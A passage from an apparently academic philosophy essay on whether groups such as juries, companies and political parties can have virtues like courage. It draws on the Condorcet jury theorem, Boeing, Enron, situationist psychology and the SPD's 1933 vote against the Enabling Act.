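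They are unsure whether the virtue belongs to the jury. A jury sits for one trial. If replacing a juror makes it a different jury, and another trial would have had other jurors, then this jury may not exist in enough different circumstances to have any broad disposition. They suggest that the virtue could then belong to the legal system, as a virtue of selecting good juries.

The legal system does seem a better candidate for virtue than a balanced jury, because the system keeps producing balanced juries, while the jurors do nothing to keep their jury balanced. But Baddorf and McKay also say that the balance might not be intentional. This is hard to reconcile with their own theory, which requires a group's virtue to be about the right thing as well as to have the right effects. If the balance is only a by-product of two lawyers each trying to win, nothing in the system is about fairness unless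 someone keeps the procedure because it is fair.

### What voting can and cannot do

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a group can be much more reliable than its members. His jury theorem concerns an odd number of people who vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. If *p* is more than half, a majority of three or more voters is right more often than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. If *p* is less than half, the majority does worse than a single voter, and larger groups do worse still.

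With three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

If each of *n* voters independently has probability *p* of being right, the probability that a majority is right is the sum of C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every *k* greater than *n*/2, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* voters are right. When *p* is 0.6, this probability is about 75 per cent with 11 voters and about 98 per cent with 101.

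Real voters often make the same mistakes as one another. Suppose half of all defendants are guilty. A prosecution-minded juror votes correctly on 80 per cent of guilty defendants but only 40 per cent of innocent ones, so she is right 60 per cent of the time. For a defence-minded juror, the two rates are reversed. The table shows how often a panel reaches the right verdict by majority vote.

| Jurors | No bias | All prosecution-minded | Split as evenly as possible |
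|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 62% | 66% |
| 11 | 75% | 62% | 77% |
| 101 | 98% | 51% | 99% |

Each juror is right equally often in every column. But when all the jurors lean towards the prosecution, adding more eventually makes the panel worse than a single juror. The panel of 101 convicts nearly everyone, including about 98 per cent of the innocent. When the two biases balance, the panel does slightly better than one with no biases. Drawing jurors by lot from an evenly divided population gives the same average results as the first column, although some panels will be lopsided.

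These figures support Baddorf and McKay's claim that a balanced jury can be reliably good, but they also show that a reliable jury needs members who respond at least a little to the evidence, and that its reliability comes partly from them. Every juror in the example does respond to it, since even the prosecution-minded ones vote to convict the guilty more often than the innocent. If all the jurors ignored the evidence, a perfectly balanced panel would be no more accurate than a coin toss. So a jury whose members are as prejudiced as Fricker imagines could be impartial between the two sides without being any good at telling who is guilty.

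The theorem is less encouraging for political parties. Members of a party's executive read the same polls and talk to the same activists, so their errors are likely to coincide. If a hundred of them copy one colleague, the majority is only as reliable as that colleague. Discussion can correct mistakes, as it does on Baddorf and McKay's jury, but it can also spread them. On linked questions, as the discursive dilemma shows, a majority can be right about each reason but wrong about what to do.

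### Faults that help

In Condorcet's theorem, the group succeeds despite its voters' mistakes, but the philosopher Paul Smart argued in 2018 that individual faults can sometimes help a group think well. He called this "mandevillian intelligence", after Bernard Mandeville, who claimed in *The Fable of the Bees* (1714) that private vices bring public benefits. Smart drew on studies of groups of people and of simulated networks. In these studies, some tendencies made an individual less likely to find the right answer but made the network more likely to settle on it quickly.

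Dogmatism may work like this in a democracy. The political philosopher Maxime Lepoutre gives an example in which rural people worry too much about jobs and city people worry too much about the environment. Rural people are therefore more inclined to look for evidence that environmental rules destroy jobs, and city people are better at finding flaws in that evidence. Neither group is fair to the other's case, but together they may uncover more of the truth than if everyone had been moderate.

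Astola extends the idea to moral vices. A wrathful person may punish people who break a group's rules when gentler members would not, which discourages others from breaking them. Astola requires the effect to be stable, so a habitual liar whose presence makes a parliament check its facts more carefully would count, but a politician who tells one lie to get a life-saving bill passed would not. Such cases are awkward for philosophers who think that all moral good comes from individual virtue, since they would have to say that the group is not really behaving well or that the vice is not really a vice. Astola responds by recognising group virtues as well as individual ones, allowing that some virtues consist in serving a good end whatever the motive, and accepting that a group may need someone in a "vicious" role.

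In one of Astola's examples, an overconfident colleague can push a group of cowardly people to behave more bravely. Political parties probably work this way at times. A party whose executive has four timid members and one reckless one, for example, might take a moderate number of risks.

But a group that takes a moderate number of risks may still take the wrong ones. The reckless member will argue as hard for staking the election on a trivial clause as on the fuel tax, and the timid members will resist both. Aristotle's mean between cowardice and rashness is what reason would choose, and averaging the two faults does not produce it. As with the jury, opposed faults can remove a bias without giving the group good judgement. If this executive regularly backs the fuel tax and drops the trivial clause, somebody on it, or something in its procedures, must be separating good risks from bad.

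### Whether groups have a general intelligence

If a group's abilities depend on how its members combine, it should be possible to measure them separately from the members' own abilities. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise as a general intelligence factor. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues reported in *Science* that groups show the same pattern. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over scarce resources. A single factor accounted for more than 40 per cent of the differences between groups' scores.

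The members' intelligence predicted this factor only weakly. The correlation was 0.15 for the group's average intelligence and 0.19 for the intelligence of its smartest member, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes (0.26), and worse if a few people did most of the talking (−0.41).

Later work has disputed both the factor and its causes. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from this and other studies in 2017 and found only weak support for a general factor. That year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three studies with 312 people in which individual intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups, while turn-taking and the number of women made no difference. A 2021 analysis by Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley,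 pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It supported the general factor and found that how a group worked together predicted its score better than its members' skills did.

The 2021 analysis has by far the largest sample, but some of the researchers who wrote it had originally proposed the factor, and its results on individual intelligence conflict with Bates and Gupta's too much to ignore. Even on the most favourable reading, these studies measure ability, which a gang of thieves could have as much as a rescue team. They also tested small groups of people who met for the experiment, and a party executive with rivalries and a history may work differently. The studies do make it plausible that capable people can form a group that performs poorly because of how they treat one another.

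### Groups that fail to use what their members know

Members' good qualities can cancel out, just as their bad ones can. *Epistemic Corruption and Political Institutions* mentions a party that is closed-minded even though each of its politicians acts open-mindedly, because their efforts cancel out. Perhaps more often, members' good qualities never influence the group's decisions, as in the well-documented case of Boeing's 737 MAX.

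In a chapter of *Group Character*, de Rooij and Boudewijn de Bruin trace the problem to 2011, when American Airlines announced that it would move some of its business to Airbus, Boeing's main rival. Airbus had fitted more efficient engines to an existing aircraft, an idea that Boeing had dismissed and then had to copy in a hurry. The 737 MAX carried its new engines further forward, which tended to push the nose up, and an aircraft whose nose rises too far can lose lift and fall. Boeing therefore added software, known as MCAS, to push the nose down automatically when a sensor showed too steep an angle.

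MCAS relied on a single sensor of a type prone to malfunction. Flight data indicated that in October 2018 and again in March 2019, the software received a false reading and pushed the nose down when nothing was wrong. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The pilots could not look up what was happening because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals. The point about independent errors applies to machines too. A system with two sensors can at least detect that they disagree, and a system with three can outvote a faulty one.

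People at Boeing knew much of this. Employees questioned the reliance on one sensor as early as 2015. Boeing told quality managers who noticed defective parts not to worry, and took them off projects if they persisted. A company analysis showed that pilots would have at most ten seconds to respond to unusual signs from the flight control system. Boeing had a procedure for passing such information to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. Boeing paid some employees, called "authorized representatives", but their job was to look after the regulator's interests. Several of them knew about the ten-second analysis and did not pass it on.

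De Rooij and de Bruin argue that an organisation that handles knowledge well typically gives people jobs that suit their intellectual virtues, supports them in using those virtues, and has safeguards for when they fall short. They think Boeing did badly at all three. To show a poor match between person and job, they rely on the industry analyst Richard Aboulafia, who thought that James McNerney, chief executive from 2005 to 2015, had the wrong character for the role. They are right not to blame the crashes directly on his appointment, since hindsight makes it easy to judge a chief executive unsuitable after a disaster. The evidence about support and safeguards is stronger, though much of it comes from the preliminary findings of a congressional inquiry in 2020.

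The managers who silenced people and the representatives who kept quiet surely deserve blame, but blaming only them, as an individualist might, doesn't explain why so many of them acted alike. The company was under pressure to sell the aircraft quickly and to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots, and the people it relied on to object depended on it for their pay. Anyone who replaced a silent representative would probably have kept quiet too. De Rooij and de Bruin say that one remedy is to give someone with no stake in a project the job of arguing against it. This is a respectable version of Astola's "vicious" role, because the objector can be as stubborn and suspicious as the job requires.

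De Rooij and de Bruin note that Fricker has described a similar culture at the BBC, the British public broadcaster. Her 2020 chapter is about "inferential inertia", her term for the vice of an institution that fails to draw the conclusions its own information supports. The BBC's failure to stop Jimmy Savile, a presenter who sexually abused children and adults over decades, shows how fear can contribute to such inertia. Goodenough reports in *Is the Jimmy Savile report really just an 'expensive whitewash'?* that a review by the judge Dame Janet Smith found that BBC staff knew of complaints and allegations about Savile, but little came of them because of a culture of fear. Some staff had heard rumours or jokes about his sexual conduct.

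It is debatable whether the BBC itself knew. An Open University article says Smith may have absolved the BBC of institutional responsibility, but argues that the "macho culture" she described amounted to institutional sexism. It also quotes the question "How could you not have known?", which Tony Hall, then the BBC's director general, accepted was still unanswered. If a group knows something only when people with the authority to act know it, scattered rumours did not mean that the BBC knew. But then its ignorance needs explaining, and an institution causes its own ignorance when its staff are too frightened to report abuse.

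*Epistemic Corruption and Political Institutions* reports that Fricker's definition of institutional vice covers culpable failures of motive and of performance. A government department might publish false figures because ministers want to hide embarrassing facts, or because its computers are out of date. Boeing's case looks like a mixture of the two, since its channels for warnings worked badly and it had a commercial reason not to repair them.

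### Outcome, procedure and character

Boeing's use of authorized representatives looked like a good procedure and could have worked well, but the company let it fail when it became inconvenient. The balanced jury can fail because conditions change. If a scandal turns nearly everyone in a city against the police, almost every juror will lean towards the defence. Selection by lot, which used to produce balanced juries, will then produce lopsided ones that acquit most guilty defendants. One of these juries may still reach the right verdict, but that would be a good outcome without a good procedure. Before the scandal, the procedure was good too, because the city's juries were reliably right under the conditions of the time.

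What happens next depends on whether anything in the legal system holds verdicts to a standard of fairness. If officials review verdicts against evidence that emerges later, notice the change and alter how they choose jurors, the system not only produces good results but also responds to the reason for wanting them, and it would probably do so again if something else went wrong. This is close to what de Rooij means by a stable trait with a good motive. If nobody checks, the earlier fairness depended on conditions that the system did nothing to maintain, and Fricker's word "shadow" seems right for it. On a purely results-based account, the old procedure was still a virtue while it lasted, which is reasonable for something like vigilance.

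Courage requires more, because it involves judging what is worth a risk. The executive with one reckless member could keep an unpopular but worthwhile policy for years because that member argues louder than the other four. If the reckless member retires and the party drops the policy at the next bad poll, the party itself was probably never brave. But if the other four review their reasons for adopting the policy, decide it is still worth the risk of losing seats, and keep it, the party has a much better claim to courage, even though all four are timid.

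## Whether group character is stable and can be measured

A party executive that keeps a risky policy after its boldest member retires has shown some stability, but a courageous agent should also be brave in many kinds of danger. In the late 1990s the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris argued from psychology experiments that most people have no traits this broad, and that circumstances explain their behaviour better than character does. If this view, known as situationism, is true of people, groups may lack such broad traits too.

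### The experiments behind situationism

Doris distinguishes a trait's stability from its consistency, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) explains. A trait is stable if a person shows it whenever a similar situation recurs, and consistent if they show it across very different situations. A clerk who never steals from the till but lies to her friends every week has a stable habit of honesty about money, which Doris would call a local trait, but she is not honest in the ordinary sense. Harman and Doris accept that most people have local traits but deny that most have consistent ones.

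One of their main pieces of evidence is a small experiment with trainee ministers. Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, sent forty students at Princeton Theological Seminary to another building to record a short talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Help was offered by 63 per cent of students who thought they had a few minutes to spare, 45 per cent of those who believed an assistant was ready for them, and 10 per cent of those who believed they were late. Some of the students were about to talk about the Good Samaritan, but this made no statistically significant difference to whether they helped.

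The percentages are uncertain because they represent only five students out of eight, ten out of 22 and one out of ten. Students assigned the Samaritan talk did help more often, by 53 per cent to 29, but a sample of forty is too small to show whether that gap was due to chance. The correlation between hurry and the amount of help was −0.42, so hurry accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation. Darley and Batson also doubted that the hurried students were callous. They thought some had not taken in what they were seeing, and others were torn between stopping and helping the person who was waiting for them.

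Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s are stronger evidence. Volunteers believed they were giving electric shocks to a man in another room, and in one well-known version 65 per cent continued to the highest setting despite his screams. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 versions with 740 volunteers and found that 43.6 per cent obeyed to the end. Eight features of the situation affected the result, including how close the volunteer was to the victim and whether other people pressed the volunteer to disobey. According to FORRT's *Replicating Milgram*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025) found in *Doubting the power of prestige* that obedience was close to Milgram's levels and that neither the location nor the framing of the study made a significant difference.

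Other evidence has proved less reliable. In a 1972 study, 88 per cent of people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with 4 per cent of those who had not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this study had replication problems, though other research has found that mood affects helping.

Even the solid results do not show that the volunteers had no character. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* describes how Milgram's volunteers sweated, trembled and tried to help the victim by stressing the right answers. They seem to have felt compassion but failed to act on it. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver think people in such experiments hold back largely for fear of embarrassment. If so, many of the volunteers lacked courage more than they lacked kindness.

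Newer research also finds more consistency than Harman and Doris would predict. Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2024), in *Cheat, cheat, repeat*, gave 1,916 people three different chances to profit by lying, up to three years apart. The reward was either money or escape from tedious work. In most cases, people who cheated once tended to cheat again. Thielmann explains in the Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?* that earlier studies compared very different situations, while this one compared similar ones. The study is therefore good evidence that traits last over time, but only modest evidence that they hold across different situations.

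Defenders of Aristotle also reply that he never thought virtue was common. Bock (2025), in *Virtue ethics and situationism*, argues that the situationist challenge still stands, partly because the two sides disagree about how robust a virtue has to be. The rarity reply is enough to keep the question of group courage open, and it means that we should not credit a group with courage merely because it has behaved well so far.

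### Whether groups are steadier than people

The philosopher Per Sandin argued in 2007 that companies probably escape the situationist challenge. He relied on Peter French's idea of a decision structure, which keeps a company acting consistently when its staff change. A company also has no moods that a small event, such as finding a dime, could improve.

De Rooij thinks this is too quick. A decision structure keeps a company working towards its usual objectives, but it may not help when something unforeseen happens. A police force, for example, might treat people fairly while the public is watching but not when it has an arrest quota to meet.

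De Rooij's broadest evidence comes from sport, where teams win more often at home. In American professional basketball, home advantage raises the chance of winning by 20.4 per cent, and the crowd may explain nearly all of it. De Rooij considers the objection that crowds affect individual players and not teams as such, and answers that tennis players and golfers get no clear benefit from playing at home. Gymnasts and boxers do, but some experts think this is because judges favour them. But team sports have referees too. If a crowd can sway a boxing judge, it can presumably sway a basketball referee, and then the home team could win more often without playing any differently.

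De Rooij's business cases are more relevant to character. He compares Boeing's lapses over the 737 MAX, as it rushed to match Airbus, to those of the hurried seminarians. His other example is Volkswagen, which had also been praised for its ethics before competition in the US market contributed to its emissions fraud.

But these pressures were not trivial, and Harman and Doris's argument relies on minor influences changing what people do. A rival that threatens a company's most important product is a serious temptation. Giving in to it shows that the company's good habits were weak, not that companies have no character. De Rooij himself says that situationists would need to show that minor influences sway groups in general, and that nobody has yet done the research.

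He also suggests that groups may need only local virtues, because most groups, such as parent-teacher committees, have narrow purposes. This works for some virtues, but it does not help in Boeing's case, because the company's failures were in designing aircraft, which is its main business. We might reasonably say that a lifeboat service has local courage if it is brave at sea but timid with its donors. But even local courage requires a group to be brave under pressure.

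Baddorf and McKay require less stability of groups. They point out that people's own dispositions are narrower and less stable than we tend to assume, so a group need not be very steady to have as strong a claim to character as a person does. The comparison is fair, but if most people fall short of courage, a group that only matches them does too.

Whether groups are steadier than individuals depends on the kind of pressure they face. Small influences that affect members separately tend to cancel out, as independent voters' mistakes do. If the moods of 25 people vary independently, their average mood varies a fifth as much as one person's. A sales target or a hostile press campaign affects everyone at once, so averaging does not remove its effect.

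Groups also create pressures of their own. In a 1969 experiment, people heard a crash and a woman's cries from the next room. Seventy per cent of those who were alone tried to help, compared with only 7 per cent of those sitting beside a stranger who did nothing. Colleagues may stay quiet about a problem in the same way when they all know about it and know that the others do too. Yet a group can be reliable even when its individual members are not. Richard Philpot and colleagues studied 219 street-camera recordings of public aggression in three countries. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four stepped in, but at least one did so in 91 per cent of cases.

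Groups' main advantage is that they can redesign the situations their members face. When two experimenters gave Milgram's volunteers contradictory orders, the volunteers stopped almost at once. An organisation can arrange for that kind of disagreement, for instance by giving a safety officer the power to contradict a manager. De Rooij cites research suggesting that people speak up more when their leaders do and when the organisation rewards those who report problems. A person can also plan ahead, by avoiding a bar or asking a friend to keep watch, but she cannot be her own independent inspector.

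A group with well-designed rules could be steadier than almost any of its members, but the people who can make those rules can usually also suspend them.

### How Enron's rules gave way

Enron had a code of ethics more than sixty pages long, and *Fortune* magazine named it America's most innovative large company six years in a row. De Rooij describes it as having been a paragon of corporate virtue until pressure to meet increasingly unrealistic targets brought it down. In 1999 its board set aside the code's rule on conflicts of interest so that the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, could run partnerships that did business with Enron. The partnerships helped the company hide losses and debts. Managers regularly ranked employees against one another and pushed out many of those at the bottom, which made it risky to object.

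In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice-president at Enron, warned the chairman, Kenneth Lay, that accounting scandals could destroy the company. Lay asked a law firm that had advised on some of the deals in question to look into her warning, and the firm recommended no wider investigation. Enron filed for bankruptcy that December.

When a rule requiring honesty stood in the way of the earnings Enron wanted to report, the company tended to set the rule aside, whether in the boardroom, in the accounts or in its treatment of staff. That looks like a fairly consistent disposition, though a bad one. A situationist could say instead that Enron behaved well until its circumstances changed, but I think the first description fits the record better. On this reading, Enron's earlier reputation was a poor guide to its character, because outsiders had mostly seen the company when honesty required little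 sacrifice.

The code was somewhat useful because it forced the board to vote openly on whether to make an exception, which left evidence of what the board valued. But a rule against Fastow's arrangement was not enough without someone outside the leadership who could refuse the exception.

### What the questionnaires measure

Business researchers have tried to measure organisational virtue directly, although *Responsible Leadership as Virtuous Leadership* notes that very few empirical studies of it exist. Rosa Chun built one of the best-known scales in 2005 by analysing the ethical values of 158 companies in the Fortune Global 500, then asking customers and employees to rate companies on adjectives normally used to describe people. Muel Kaptein's 2008 "corporate ethical virtues" model instead relies on employees' reports of conditions at work, such as whether their supervisor sets a good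 example and whether anyone asks them to act against their conscience. Kim Cameron and colleagues asked staff about qualities such as compassion and forgiveness, and compared the answers with how well each organisation performed. *Organizational virtue orientation and family firms* applies Chun's six categories of virtue to companies' letters to shareholders.

| Measure | Data | What it covers | Main result |
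|---|---|---|---|
| Chun | 2,548 customers and employees | Integrity, empathy, warmth, courage, conscientiousness, zeal | The ratings fell into these six groups, which Chun checked against satisfaction |
| Kaptein | Employees' answers to 58 questions | Clear expectations, example set by supervisors, example set by management, means to act well, commitment, visibility of conduct, openness to discussion, rewards and penalties | The answers fell into these eight groups |
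| Cameron and colleagues | Staff of 18 organisations | Optimism, trust, compassion, integrity, forgiveness | Higher scores went with better performance |
| *Organizational virtue orientation and family firms* | Shareholder letters from large US companies | Chun's six categories | Family firms scored higher on empathy, warmth and zeal, and lower on courage |

None of these measures tests courage in the sense of facing danger for a good end. Chun's scale has a category called "courage", but its adjectives include "ambitious", "achievement-oriented" and "leading". Enron in 2000 would probably have scored very well on it, while a cautious family firm that refused to sell a dangerous product might score badly.

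The shareholder letters show what a company wants investors to think of it, and customers' ratings show its reputation. Employees know more, and Kaptein's questions draw on their knowledge by asking about particular conditions. A question about what happens to people who report misconduct might well have revealed the fear at Enron. But the answers describe what the workplace is like for employees, which researchers often call its ethical climate. Climate can help cause good conduct, but a company with a friendly and open office may still compromise its standards when a large contract is at stake.

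Averages can also hide important differences within a group. Suppose employees rate their company's honesty from 1 to 5. In one company, everybody gives it a 4. In another, three quarters give it a 5 and one quarter give it a 1. Both companies average 4, but the quarter who gave the low rating may be the finance department. Most of Enron's employees did not work on Fastow's partnerships and could have sincerely praised the company's honesty.

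The link between virtue and performance is also hard to interpret. Caza, Barker and Cameron (2004), in *Ethics and Ethos*, explain it by two effects. Virtue "amplifies" because people who see good conduct are moved to copy it, and "buffers" because trust helps an organisation survive shocks such as job cuts. Both effects are plausible, but it is also easier for a successful company to be forgiving, and people who know their company is doing well may rate everything about it more generously. A survey taken at one time cannot separate these explanations.

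Meyer's *An Interactionist Account of Collective Epistemic Virtue* (2025) improves on this by following German police recruits through three waves of surveys. Recruits who saw their organisation as intellectually humble tended to become humbler themselves. But those who saw a sharper decline in the organisation's culture later showed greater gains in their own virtues, perhaps because disappointment made them more critical. If that finding is correct, averaging members' virtues could miss a decline in the force, because some members may improve as the force gets worse. However, Meyer still measures the organisation by how recruits perceive it.

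A deeper problem is what a total score would mean. Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness*, point out that a score may reflect an underlying trait that causes the separate results, or may only summarise them. Social status, for instance, is measured partly by income and education, but a rise in status need not raise both. They think measuring a single virtue is easier than measuring overall goodness, though still difficult. For organisations, this favours dropping the total and testing for one virtue at a time.

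### What a better test would look like

A better test would record what a group does. The economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters have done this for one vice, racial discrimination. In a 2022 study, they sent about 83,000 invented job applications to 108 of the largest US companies and varied the applicants' names at random. Employers replied to applicants with distinctively Black names about two percentage points less often than to those with distinctively white names. About a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of this gap. The applications went to many branches, so the pattern reflects something about each company that one manager's prejudice could not explain. The study does not show why the companies behaved as they did.

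The test would also need many situations. Suppose a police force's fairness in one situation, compared with that of other forces, has a correlation of only 0.2 with its fairness in another. One observation would then say very little about the force. If *r* is the correlation between single situations, the correlation between the averages of two sets of *k* comparable situations is:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

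With *r* at 0.2, this gives 0.71 for ten situations and 0.83 for twenty. A force's average can therefore be quite predictable even when its separate acts are not. This is also a reason to be careful with the seminary experiment, which observed each student once. But we cannot predict from a good average what the force will do in a rare crisis, when courage matters most.

For that reason, some of the situations must be ones where the force has something to lose by acting fairly. Researchers could compare how it treats suspects with cameras on and off, and in ordinary months and months when it is about to miss an arrest target. The result should be a profile of its behavior across situations rather than a single score. The psychologist Walter Mischel and his colleagues made similar profiles of children at a summer camp, recording how each child behaved when a peer teased him or an adult warned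 him. Two children could be equally aggressive overall but react to different things. A profile of the police force might show that it is fair under criticism from the press but not under pressure from its own targets, which would tell its leaders what to fix.

Researchers cannot put a company in serious danger to see how it behaves, so a test of courage would have to rely on past crises. One advantage of studying groups rather than individuals is that groups leave minutes, emails and drafts, which can show whether they understood a danger and why they accepted it. Officials often write minutes with later readers in mind, so the best evidence would come from decisions the group did not expect anyone to examine.

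Finally, the test should continue after people leave. If a company still recalls faulty products promptly under a third chief executive and a largely new staff, the habit probably does not belong to one person. To check whether the company simply hires careful people, researchers could compare how newcomers behaved in their previous jobs with how they behave after they arrive.

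## Testing the accounts on a political party and a rebel movement

The records of two past crises are good enough to test the accounts. In March 1933, the German Social Democrats voted against the law that made Hitler a dictator. The African National Congress (ANC), which fought white minority rule in South Africa, had promised to respect the laws of war and then had to decide what to do about torture in its own camps.

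### The vote of 23 March 1933

The Enabling Act let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that contradicted the constitution. Parliament passed it by 444 votes to 94, and all 94 votes against came from Social Democrats. The government had annulled the Communists' 81 seats. The Social Democrats had won 120 seats earlier that month, but the authorities had since arrested some of their deputies, and others had fled. In a lecture printed in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Otto Wels — Mut und Verpflichtung* (2023), the historian Heinrich August Winkler says that some deputies of Jewish descent reported sick with the agreement of the parliamentary group's leaders.

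The danger was plain to everyone who attended. Police arrested Julius Leber on his way to the opera house where parliament was meeting and kept him in custody. They also seized Carl Severing, a former interior minister, outside the building and did not release him until the vote. Armed men from the Nazi paramilitary forces, the SA and SS, stood in a half-circle behind the Social Democrats' seats. Wilhelm Hoegner, one of the deputies, recalled that friends in the Catholic Centre Party had warned that the Nazis planned a massacre and that the group would be lucky if half of it survived. Deputies voted by name, so nobody could hide their vote. Severing walked past the SA and SS men to the ballot box with his "no" card in his raised hand.

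The Social Democrats could not stop the law by voting no. Some people later claimed that the party could have blocked it by staying away, because a change to the constitution needed two thirds of all deputies to be present. Severing called this nonsense, and the arithmetic supports him. Parliament had 647 seats before the government annulled any, so two thirds was 432, and the 444 deputies who voted yes were enough by themselves. Even if all 120 Social Democrats and all 81 Communists had been there to vote no, the yes side would have had almost 69 per cent. The party could still refuse in public. Severing thought it had a duty to do so, even if that invited its own political death sentence, because people could later have explained away its empty seats.

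The deputies did not agree at first on whether to attend, and their memories of the argument conflict. *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933* (Morsey 2010) prints several of these recollections. Karl Höltermann, who led a republican defence league, wanted to send a sharp protest and leave town. Josef Felder recalled Louise Schroeder jumping up to say she would go "even if they tear me to pieces". According to Hoegner, the group chose to attend and made the decision binding on every member. Otto Buchwitz, however, thought the group would have stayed away if its leaders had called a vote that morning. Instead they sent three deputies to speak to the government. Wilhelm Frick, the Nazi interior minister, told them that the Social Democrats were free to stay away but that the government would not consider the lives of individuals. In Buchwitz's account, a large majority decided to go only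 after this.

If Buchwitz was right, the decision to attend is poor evidence of courage, since the deputies may have thought it more dangerous to stay away. It is hard to know whom to believe. Buchwitz published his account in 1950 in communist East Germany, where criticism of the old Social Democratic leadership was welcome. Hoegner and Felder wrote decades after the event as respected Social Democrats in the West, and had their own reasons to remember the party kindly. But Frick's threat cannot explain the vote. A deputy who attended out of fear could still have abstained or voted yes, and Centre Party colleagues were begging the Social Democrats to do so or leave, yet all 94 voted no.

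The party was also careful. The deputies weighed every sentence of the speech their chairman, Otto Wels, was to give, and they cut one that protested against the treatment of the Communists. Felder says they cut it because several speakers blamed the Communists for helping to destroy the republic, and because it might have caused an uproar that drowned out Wels and set off a hunt for party officials across the country. The journalist Rudolf Olden complained in 1935 that Wels had the most visible platform in the world and used it to insist that Social Democrats were patriots too, when he should have denounced the arrests. Olden had a point about solidarity, but his complaint is weaker as a criticism of the party's courage, because a brave speaker may leave something out to make sure that people hear the rest.

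### Whether the courage belonged to the party

Unlike the delegates in the secret ballot case, the deputies in 1933 shared the party's danger. Many later went to prison or into exile. The government seized the party's property on 10 May, which German History in Documents and Images treats as the party's effective end in Germany, and banned the party in June. The party can therefore count as brave on nearly every account, which makes the vote a poor case for choosing between them, though two details are more useful.

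Wels was not the only person who could have given the speech. In a biographer's account that Morsey quotes, Rudolf Breitscheid had told the group that he was too ill to speak, and several younger deputies, including Kurt Schumacher, volunteered. Wels insisted on doing it himself, although he had left a sanatorium against medical advice and his colleagues feared that his heart would fail at the lectern. If he had collapsed, someone else would have read much the same text. The party's decision therefore explains why the speech took place better than Wels's character does, though his character explains why he was the one who gave it. An individualist can correctly answer that someone would have stepped in only because the group had several brave people in it.

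The second detail is that Buchwitz opposed attending but went because the group had decided to. He accepted the risk even though he disagreed with the party's judgment of it. He voted no with the rest, and someone struck him on the back of the neck as he left. His decision to attend fits Fricker's account, on which members who have made a joint commitment can hold one another to it. It also fits Cordell's, on which a deputy can have courage for the party's work that he might not show on his own behalf. It does not fit simple summativism, which would require us to know whether most of the 94 were brave apart from politics, and we have no way to tell.

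The vote was one act, and later events make it harder to call the party brave in a lasting sense. Wels and other leaders went abroad in May. On 17 May Hitler asked parliament to approve a declaration on foreign policy, and Frick told the Social Democrats that the lives of their imprisoned colleagues could depend on how they voted. The leaders abroad wanted the remaining deputies to stay away, but most attended and voted with the Nazis.

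I think it would be too harsh to conclude that the party's courage had lasted only eight weeks, because the danger had changed. In March the deputies had mainly risked themselves, but in May the government threatened its prisoners, who had no say in the matter. Giving way to protect a hostage is not obviously cowardly. But the vote does show that the party's firmness had limits, and that the Nazis had found them. The March debate had already raised the worry that attending might help the regime. According to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Otto Wels — Mut und Verpflichtung* (2008), the deputy Toni Pfülf, who killed herself on 8 June, feared that foreigners would notice the appearance of a working parliament more than the party's no.

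By then it was doubtful whether there was still one party to judge. Wels and his colleagues were building an organisation in exile, while a group in Berlin under Paul Löbe tried to keep the party legal and, on 19 June, elected its own leadership without any Jewish members. In *The political theory of parties*, Wolkenstein (2019) takes Edmund Burke's definition of a party as the starting point of modern defences of parties. Burke defined a party as a body of people united to promote the national interest on a principle they all accept, whereas a faction serves itself. We cannot use this definition to tell which half of the divided party was the party, because both halves claimed the same principle.

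Theories of group agency handle this case better. A group agent needs a single way of settling what it thinks, and the Social Democrats had one in March, because the deputies argued, voted and accepted the result. By late June two bodies each claimed to decide for the party, and neither accepted the other's decisions. So there may be no answer to whether the party was still brave in June, although we can ask whether the exiles were, and whether Löbe's group was. An ordinary faction does less damage than a split like this. The deputies who lost the argument in March were a faction of sorts, but the party could still act because they accepted the result.

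### Discipline and courage under compulsion

If Hoegner is right that the group bound its members to attend, some of them may have gone only because they had to. In Book 3 of the *Ethics*, Aristotle lists five things that people mistake for courage. Citizen soldiers stand firm because they want honour and fear disgrace or legal penalties. Professionals stand firm because they have training and better weapons, and they are the first to run when the odds turn against them. Others act from anger, from confidence built on past victories, or from ignorance of the danger. Aristotle considers citizen soldiers the closest to truly courageous. He ranks them above soldiers whose commanders force them to fight, like the Trojans whom Hector threatens to leave for the dogs if he catches them hanging back. Soldiers who are forced to fight act from fear rather than shame, he says, and people should be brave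 because it is noble, not because someone makes them.

We can ask whether a group's firmness, like a person's, comes from ignorance of the danger, confidence or discipline rather than courage. The Social Democrats knew the danger, since the police arrested Severing on the doorstep. Few of them can have been confident, though Buchwitz thought that some colleagues hoped to earn mercy by behaving well. The remaining alternative to courage is that discipline kept them firm.

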